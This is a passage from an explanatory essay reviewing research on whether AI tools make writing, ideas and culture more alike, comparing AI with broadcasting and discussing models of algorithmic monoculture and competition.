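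Moon and colleagues tested whether human ideas are more varied simply because people have more bad ones, using university admissions essays, unusual uses for objects and solutions to a personal problem. They gave high scores to responses that were far from the common groups of ideas or did not fit neatly into any one group. Most suggested uses for a brick, for example, involve building something or holding something down, while grinding it up to make dye is much rarer. Human responses scored about one standard deviation higher than those of GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. People's ideas for the brick were also more widely spread than the combined ideas of 66 models.

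The human responses furthest from the AI's did better on five of nine measures, including an automatic creativity score and the applicants' later university grades, and about the same on the other four. Most of these links were weak, but they count against the view that AI merely leaves out people's poor ideas.

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compares models released since 2023 and finds that their answers to open-ended requests have become more alike. Better instructions reduce this similarity somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tests instructions meant to steer models away from obvious ideas,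 likewise reports that individual ideas became more novel but different models still gave similar solutions. Those solutions relied heavily on digital technology.

### Pictures of pictures

Researchers have found the most extreme convergence when they leave models to respond to one another. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment by Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau. One model made a picture from a written prompt, a second described it, and the first made a new picture from that description. The researchers ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each, starting from varied prompts. The pictures ended up as variations on just 12 themes, such as stormy lighthouses and palace interiors.

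The same thing happened with longer prompts, more randomness and several other models, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. Hintze thinks the main cause is that the training pictures show what people usually photograph. Repetition probably adds to the effect, since each caption leaves out most of the picture and the image model fills the gaps with whatever normally goes with those words. In loops of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes stayed the same for hundreds of rounds, then suddenly switched to another generic theme.

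Few people use AI this way. An illustrator can reject a dull picture or return to the original idea, but nobody in the loop could do either. People who took turns drawing pictures and describing them might also drift towards familiar scenes.

An experiment with stories suggests that human participation can reverse the loss of variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI or both produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only network started with the most varied stories but gradually lost variety. The mixed network started about as varied as the human-only one and finished as the most varied of the three.

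### When AI rewrites a person's work

Asking a model to revise a finished text leaves less to human choice than asking it for an idea. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) divided essays into three groups by how well their parts fitted together. Scores for this ranged from 2.09 to 3.49 before AI revised the essays, and from 4.07 to 4.12 afterwards. The weakest essays improved the most, which left almost no difference between the groups on this measure.

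The average score for original structure fell from 2.86 to 2.05 among the 34 most original essays and rose from 1.00 to 1.72 among the 505 least original. Some of this could be a statistical effect, because essays picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when marked again. That effect cannot easily explain the first result, since all the essays ended up above the original range.

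Revision by AI can also change what a writer means. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used 86 essays written before ChatGPT existed, along with experts' comments and the writers' own revisions. When models revised the essays in response to the comments, they changed the arguments as well as the style. They roughly doubled the amount of emotional language, both positive and negative.

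### People working with AI

When people stay in charge of the work, the results are much less consistent. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combines earlier experiments in which people worked with AI and finds that this collaboration reduced the diversity of ideas by about 0.86 standard deviations. The effect is large but based on only six estimates, too few to separate results by model or task.

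*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that also found convergence. In one, argumentative essays written with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, were more alike, with less variety in their words and main points. In the other, ChatGPT users had more ideas and developed them further than users of a creativity tool without a language model, but the ideas of different ChatGPT users were closer in meaning.

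The size of the loss may depend on who supplies the ideas. Doshi and Hauser's writers could get a plot from AI before they had written anything. Su and colleagues mention a study in which writers who thought of their own ideas before getting AI help had more original ideas than writers who had help from the start. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) tested different ways of dividing story writing between people and AI. The similarity of the stories' genres rose from 0.53 to about 0.59 when AI did most of the creative work, but did not rise significantly when people helped to choose the idea and outline the story. Two stories of the same genre can still be very different, so this measures only one kind of similarity.

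Varied suggestions can also prevent convergence. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots that a model generated while adopting ten invented characters, or personas. It attributes the earlier loss of diversity to giving everyone the same kind of help. Su and colleagues cite another experiment in which seeing many AI-generated examples made people's ideas more varied as a group.

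*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports one of the clearest contrary results. Researchers randomly allowed some students to use AI while they studied a topic and wrote an essay. Permission raised the share of text that a detector attributed to AI by 22 percentage points, from 6.6 per cent in the group without it. But the average similarity of the essays rose by only 0.003 from 0.788, too little to distinguish from chance.

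Many of the students used AI mainly to explain ideas, so they may still have decided for themselves what to write. They had also all read the same material, and their essays were already very similar to it, so there may have been little variety for AI to reduce.

People who ask AI for ideas may end up with a narrower range of them. Moon and colleagues compared 100 people who thought of uses for a fork with help from GPT-4 to 193 people who did so unaided. The unaided ideas were more varied, by about 0.4 standard deviations. But the two groups came from separate studies, so something other than AI could account for part of the difference.

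*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have tested only a few combinations of people, tasks and models. Much of the evidence for convergence also comes from GPT-4 or older models and from people who wrote for less than an hour. This evidence cannot show whether writers who use AI every day gradually adopt its patterns or learn to avoid them.

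### Petitions, novels and scientific papers

Outside the laboratory, nearly a quarter of more than five million sampled webpages contained AI-generated text by August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Such text was most common on pages with few important links to them and least common on the best-connected pages, so a typical reader probably sees less of it than the overall figure suggests.

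The strongest causal evidence comes from an online petition platform that gave people in some countries an AI writing tool. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares changes in those countries with changes elsewhere, as Koenig did with cities that gained a television station. Access to AI raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, a 23 per cent increase on the earlier level of 0.24. Petitioners had their own causes and chose whether to use the tool, so their task was much closer to ordinary writing than an assigned story is.

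The size of that effect depends on the measure. As the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) states, similarity scores based on embeddings respond to the length of a text. If AI led people to write longer petitions, the scores could change even if the petitions' content did not become more alike. Counting shared words can miss similarities between texts. *Echoes in AI* (2025) discusses several AI-written endings to a story by Franz Kafka that use different words. A word count would treat them as new, but readers find them conventional and alike.

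The evidence from scientific papers is mixed. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) examined more than 26,000 papers in eight fields from 2015 to 2025. They compared each year's papers with a fixed number from the previous five years, so that the growth of the literature could not by itself produce more matches. The share of text closely resembling a recent paper averaged 0.43 per cent until 2020 and reached 1.34 per cent in 2025. That share is still small, but a quarter of papers in 2025 contained at least one such passage. Pairs of passages that made essentially the same scientific point also became much more common.

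The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. Doron-Arad and Mossel think AI may have sped up a change already under way, but they did not measure AI use and do not claim to have found the main cause.

By contrast, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* that vocabulary has recently become more varied in papers from CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. They analysed 14,262 papers going back to 1982. Words typical of AI, such as "delve", peaked around 2024 and then faded. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, but by 2026 the overlap had returned to its usual level.

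These findings can both be true, because papers with varied vocabularies can still contain similar passages. If every author started using the same ten unusual words, each paper would have a richer vocabulary but the papers would be more alike. The fall in shared phrases is therefore better evidence against lasting convergence at CHI than the growth in vocabulary is.

Research on commercial fiction gives better evidence of how widely AI text can sell than of whether it makes books more alike. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon. In a fifth of them, a detector attributed more than 25 per cent of the text to AI. These books accounted for 12.1 per cent of sales around their release. Among the bestsellers, they contained more rare phrases from existing books than novels with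 no detected AI text. This suggests borrowing, but novels that borrow from many different books can still differ from one another.

Readers may limit convergence if they dislike writing that sounds like AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. In 2025, 56 per cent of applicants sent at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme prohibited it. Essays had improved on average since ChatGPT's release. In the two previous years, however, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points compared with similar applicants. Admissions staff also gave lower marks to essays they believed AI had written. Such a penalty gives applicants a reason to avoid a recognisable AI style, though the study did not measure how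 alike the essays were.

### Writers from different countries

AI could also reduce differences between groups of writers. People writing in English often leave traces of their first language in their grammar and word choice. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that these traces have weakened in research abstracts since language models came into use. They weakened further when one model rewrote every abstract in an experiment. The experiment gives an upper limit on AI's present effect, because many authors do not use AI and others use it for only a few sentences.

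*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) reports another form of convergence. Articles from countries where English is not the main language had scored higher for novelty, measured from their abstracts, than articles from English-speaking countries, but the gap narrowed after 2022. The study had no data on which authors had used AI, and changes in topics or editors' decisions could have produced the same result.

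Sourati and colleagues at the University of Southern California consider such convergence part of a wider risk. In a review published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026, they bring together evidence on style, opinions and reasoning, and argue that models favour the views of English-speaking and better-off people. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, describes the review as an opinion paper. The review's evidence that models produce less varied text is stronger than its evidence that they change how people think, since much of the research it covers tested models without users.

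A second paper from the same university, led by Yalda Daryani, focuses on culture. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* reports that models often give American or European examples even when people write to them in other languages. Daryani and colleagues suggest training models on material from more cultures and having reviewers judge answers by more than one cultural standard. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group is an easier remedy, but Sourati and colleagues cite studies in which this produced the group's average opinion or a stereotype instead of the range of views its members held.

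## Whether AI resembles broadcasting

*The Late Show with Stephen Colbert* ended on 21 May 2026, and a Bloomberg reporter called its cancellation a sign of "the decline of monoculture". Other critics were using the same word to complain that AI makes everything alike. *The contradiction of 'monoculture'*, by the marketing professor Maria Rodas (2026), traces the term to farming, where it means growing a single crop over a large area. This is efficient, but one pest can destroy the whole harvest. Music critics adopted the word in the 1980s and 1990s to describe the dominance of a few television networks, magazines and record companies.

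Rodas argues that people who mourn the monoculture miss a shared audience, while people who fear it dislike works that are all the same. The first complaint is about concentration and the second about similarity, so both can be justified at once. The shared audience has not vanished entirely. About 106 million Americans, nearly half the population, watched the last episode of *M\*A\*S\*H* in 1983. Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show in 2026 drew 128 million, more than a third of a larger population. Those viewers disagreed about the show, which some saw as an overdue celebration of Latin Americans, while others objected to hearing so much Spanish.

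### Three predictions

The critic Kyle Chayka thinks AI continues a flattening that was already under way. His book *Filterworld* (2024) blames recommendation systems, the software that chooses what each user of a site sees, for rewarding safe and easily categorised work. He finished the book before ChatGPT appeared. In *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (2025), he extends the complaint to AI, which he calls "a technology of averages".

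Chayka relies on three small experiments. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students wrote about whether fortunate people have a greater duty to help others. Those who used ChatGPT all argued that fortunate people do, while some of the other students criticised philanthropy. At Cornell, Indians and Americans wrote about their favourite foods and festivals. An AI tool that suggested words made the two groups' writing more alike and more Western. Pizza and Christmas were the most common answers. At Santa Clara University, people who used ChatGPT to think of ideas produced a narrower range than people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards printed with cryptic advice.

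Everyone with the cards had the same deck, so a shared source need not produce shared ideas. But a card gives only a vague hint that the person has to turn into an answer, whereas ChatGPT supplies the answer. This difference supports Chayka's concern about AI, but the earlier flattening he attributes to recommendation algorithms is harder to establish. A review in the Dublin Review of Books questions how directly *Filterworld* connects causes to effects, and national music charts grew less alike in the years when recommendation systems spread. Chayka also told Matteo Pini, in *How algorithms flattened culture*, that people no longer know what others are watching or hearing, although "the biggest hits are still massive". His argument is therefore mainly about how similar works are to one another.

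Quillette's *AI and the End of Common Culture*, published in January 2026, predicts that audiences will break up completely because works that cost less to make need fewer customers. A program that costs $10 million to develop might need a million customers to break even, but only 100,000 if the cost falls to $1 million. When creation costs nothing, a work needs only one customer, and the result is "cultural niches of one". The essay also cites the decline in audiences for the final episodes of popular comedies, from 76 million for *Seinfeld* in 1998 to 18 million for *The Big Bang Theory* in 2019.

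Works that cost less to make can survive on smaller audiences, but they can still attract large ones. Recording and uploading a song has been cheap for years, and the biggest singers still have enormous audiences. If Adler is right that people enjoy what they can discuss with friends, a story made for one person lacks part of a popular story's appeal. Doug Shapiro (2026), in *Infinite Content*, expects software to let people alter any film or book to suit themselves, but thinks many will usually want the standard version. Someone also still has to spend time asking for a work and deciding whether it is any good.

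Chayka and Quillette could both be right. If a million parents each asked a model for a bedtime story, every story would have an audience of one family, and the effective number of stories would be a million. Yet most of them might be about a shy dragon who makes a friend, in which case families would have lost the shared book without gaining much variety.

A third group of writers expects neither outcome, because earlier fears about new media mostly proved unfounded. The Genetic Literacy Project describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which journalists spread fear of an invention, the disaster doesn't happen, and the alarmists move on to the next one. Scientific American compares AI "slop", or low-quality output, to the work of Grub Street, the London district where impoverished writers produced pamphlets and sensational stories in the early 1700s. The elite mocked these writers, who were helping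 to create the first mass-print culture. When the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubted that AI could make art, one angry reader replied that people had written the same thing about electric guitars and video games. Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture* quotes this reply but is concerned with variety, which AI could reduce even if some of its output were art.

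### Whether old alarms are evidence

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticises the use of past false alarms to dismiss new fears, as in the claim that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He is writing about the dangers of AI in general, but his reasoning also applies to culture. A single false alarm shows only that alarms can be false. To predict anything from such cases, one would have to show that they outnumber the cases in which people worried too little, as they did about tobacco and lead in petrol. Alexander doubts that anyone has made, or could make, such a count.

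A fact should change someone's mind only if it is more likely under one theory than under another. Someone who looks for a past warning that proved wrong will find one whether or not AI is about to make culture more uniform, so finding one is hardly evidence either way.

Some of the fears usually cited as false alarms were at least partly justified. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander points out that coffee houses did help bring about revolutions in England and France. Mumbrella's *Dismiss AI slop at your peril* says that critics in the 1980s called the news channel CNN "Chicken Noodle News", but concedes that they were partly right, since round-the-clock news favoured speed over careful checking.

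The record of film and broadcasting is just as mixed. People who expected television to erase regional accents were mostly wrong. Critics were right that a few networks dominated American viewing, but that dominance ended when viewers had more channels. Naked Capitalism's *AI-Induced Cultural Stagnation Is No Longer Speculation* (2026) concedes to sceptics that film did not kill theatre. That is true of Broadway, but film ended most touring drama in small towns. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* likewise finds that some earlier cultural technologies had limited effects while others transformed societies. A past case is therefore useful mainly when the new technology works in the same way.

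### AI and a television network

AI differs from network television on three of the four points in this table, and only partly resembles it on the number of suppliers.

| | American network television, about 1975 | AI writing and image tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does everyone receive the same work? | Yes, at the same hour | No, each request produces a new one |
| What does a new work cost? | A great deal, spread over a national audience | Very little, once a company has trained the model |
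| How many suppliers are there? | Three networks with almost the whole audience | A few leading companies and many smaller models |
| What does the technology do? | Delivers finished works | Helps people compose their own |

Television concentrated audiences by sending everyone the same programme. AI does not have to do this, and its low costs remove the main reason for aiming every work at a large audience. On these two points, the history of broadcasting gives little reason to expect AI to concentrate audiences.

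AI most closely resembles broadcasting in having few suppliers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day. By late 2026, more than a billion people were using AI. Bijean Ghafouri's *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network in which a few models broadcast to a vast number of users. The users receive different texts, but those texts can all share the same habits of wording and thought.

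A company's share of users alone does not measure this influence, because rival models may give similar answers. Suppose three companies each have a third of all users, and each company's model always gives the same answer to a given question. If the models never agree with one another, two users picked at random have a one in three chance of receiving the same answer, and the effective number of answers (one divided by that chance) is 3. If each pair of models agrees on 80 per cent of questions, the chance rises to 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.8, or about 87 per cent, and the effective number drops to 1.15, only slightly more than with a single company.

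AI differs most from broadcasting in that it helps to compose what people write. Viewers in Jerusalem could retell *Dallas* in their own way, but an Indian writer who accepts a suggested phrase puts it into her own work. Mor Naaman, who helped run the Cornell experiment, told Chayka that such suggestions can change "not only what you write but what you think". Television did not change how people spoke, but this is weak evidence that AI will not change how they write.

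The drum machines and synthesisers of the 1980s may be a better precedent for AI than the broadcasting networks, because musicians used them to make their own songs. Mauch and colleagues found sameness in the charts of those years, but it did not last. This is only one case, however. A language model can also supply more of a work than a drum machine, which supplies a sound but not the subject, the argument or the words.

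### Two employers and one algorithm

People can also use AI to choose among existing works or candidates. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make such choices worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. This harm can occur in ordinary conditions, whereas earlier warnings had concentrated on sudden shocks, like a disease that attacks a single crop.

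In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest name still available on its list. A firm can get its list from its own recruiter or from an algorithm that gives both firms the same list. An invented example with three applicants, two good and one bad, shows how this can go wrong. The good applicants are equally likely to appear in either order, and the bad one appears in these positions:

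| Position of the bad applicant | Recruiter's list | Algorithm's list |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 40% | 45% |
| Last | 40% | 45% |

The algorithm makes half as many mistakes at the top of the list. A firm's chance of hiring a good applicant then depends on what both firms do:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 74% | 72% |
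| Firm uses the algorithm | 82% | 72.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 72.5 per cent chance of a good hire, compared with 74 per cent if both had used their own recruiters. The chance is lower because the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the same list, which is the bad applicant 45 per cent of the time. When both use recruiters, the second firm has an independent opinion and hires badly only 32 per cent of the time. The average chance of a good hire is highest, at 77 per cent, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter.

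Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly natural conditions, some algorithm has this effect however accurate the recruiters are. A sufficiently accurate algorithm does not cause this harm, since a perfect list would serve both firms well. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms pursuing their own interests achieve at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. This guarantee requires every source to be more likely to rank two applicants correctly than wrongly. If sources are badly biased, the loss can be much greater.

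The same reasoning could apply to publishers who use one model to screen manuscripts, but it concerns the quality of what they choose, not its variety. A more direct danger for an unusual novel is that every publisher rejects it for the same reason. If ten editors judge it independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If all ten follow the same model, that chance falls to 10 per cent.

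### Whether competition restores variety

Writers and artists have a reason to differ from their rivals, because those who make the same thing must share its audience. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) asks whether this pressure is enough to undo the sameness that AI produces. In his simplest case, two producers use the same AI tool, and each can make one of two kinds of work, with audiences worth 3 and 2. If both make the same kind, they split its audience.

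A producer without a rival would always make the more popular kind. If both did so, each would earn 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching. Let p be the probability with which each makes the popular kind. Neither can gain by changing it when the two kinds pay equally well:

3 × (1 − p/2) = 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2)

The brackets give the average share of the audience that a producer keeps, allowing for the chance that the rival has made the same kind. The solution is p = 4/5, so competition has brought in some variety. But the two would serve the most demand in total at p = 3/5:

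| Probability of the popular kind | Effective number of kinds | Total value served |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no competitive pressure) | 1 | 3.0 |
| 4/5 (competition) | 1.47 | 3.6 |
| 3/5 (best for both together) | 1.92 | 3.8 |

Competition produces less variety than is best because a producer gains by taking half of a rival's audience, even though this serves nobody new. Steiner's radio stations duplicated country music for the same reason. Raghavan proves that variety increases with more producers or a heavier penalty for similarity, but never exceeds the best level.

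His proofs assume that rewording a request cannot change which answers a tool ranks highest. To check this, he had six small language models play Scattergories, in which players name something in a given category that starts with a given letter. In his version, players who gave the same answer shared the point. Switching among eleven wordings changed a model's ranking of answers much less than switching models did, so the assumption was roughly right.

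The best model also depended on the number of players. Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 per cent of the time when playing alone, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 only 68 per cent. But Phi-3.5 could give a wider range of correct answers, and in larger games most players did better with it. A company could therefore win customers with a model that scores worse on ordinary tests but differs from its rivals. The players were simulated and used models from 2024, so the results are not evidence about the market shares of today's products.

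Competition encourages variety only where people lose something by producing similar work. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to set homework. They lose nothing if other teachers set the same problems, unless someone publishes the answers. The same is true of most emails and wedding speeches. Raghavan's result is therefore more reassuring about commercial novels and advertisements than about everyday writing. AI companies may also prefer a bland product that suits everyone. The novelist Vauhini Vara told Chayka that "you have economies of scale if everything is the same".

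### Standard ideas that travel

Ghafouri accepts that AI makes knowledge more uniform within each field but argues that this could increase variety overall. Specialists' vocabularies keep outsiders from using their ideas, and a model can restate those ideas in standard language. In Ghafouri's example, a city planner asks a model to explain fungal networks as if they were a transport system, and learns principles for designing more resilient routes.

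Suppose, for illustration, that two fields have ten ideas each. That allows 100 pairings between them, but because of jargon people can make only one. AI then narrows each field to five standard ideas, which leaves 25 possible pairings. If people can now understand 40 per cent of those, the number of usable pairings rises from 1 to 10. If they can understand only 4 per cent, the number stays at 1, and each field has lost half its ideas.

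Ghafouri thinks the outcome depends on how people use the tool. The model has to translate ideas well and save people effort, and people have to question, select and rearrange what it gives them. Ghafouri multiplies these three factors, so if people accept the first answer, the benefit disappears however good the translation is. But the ease that makes AI useful also encourages people to do this. Max Kreminski, who worked on the Santa Clara experiment, observed that ChatGPT users began with many ideas of their own and gradually shifted to choosing among ChatGPT's.

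The argument also holds only if unusual ideas survive the standardising. Ghafouri cites research on millions of scientific papers that found the most influential ones combine mostly conventional sources with a few from distant fields. If a model passes on only the best-known ideas of each field, more people will be able to combine ideas, but they will be combining the same ones. No one has yet tested Ghafouri's theory directly. The paper proposes an experiment in which people solve problems that span several fields while researchers vary how well the AI translates, how much it summarises and whether people have to criticise its answers.
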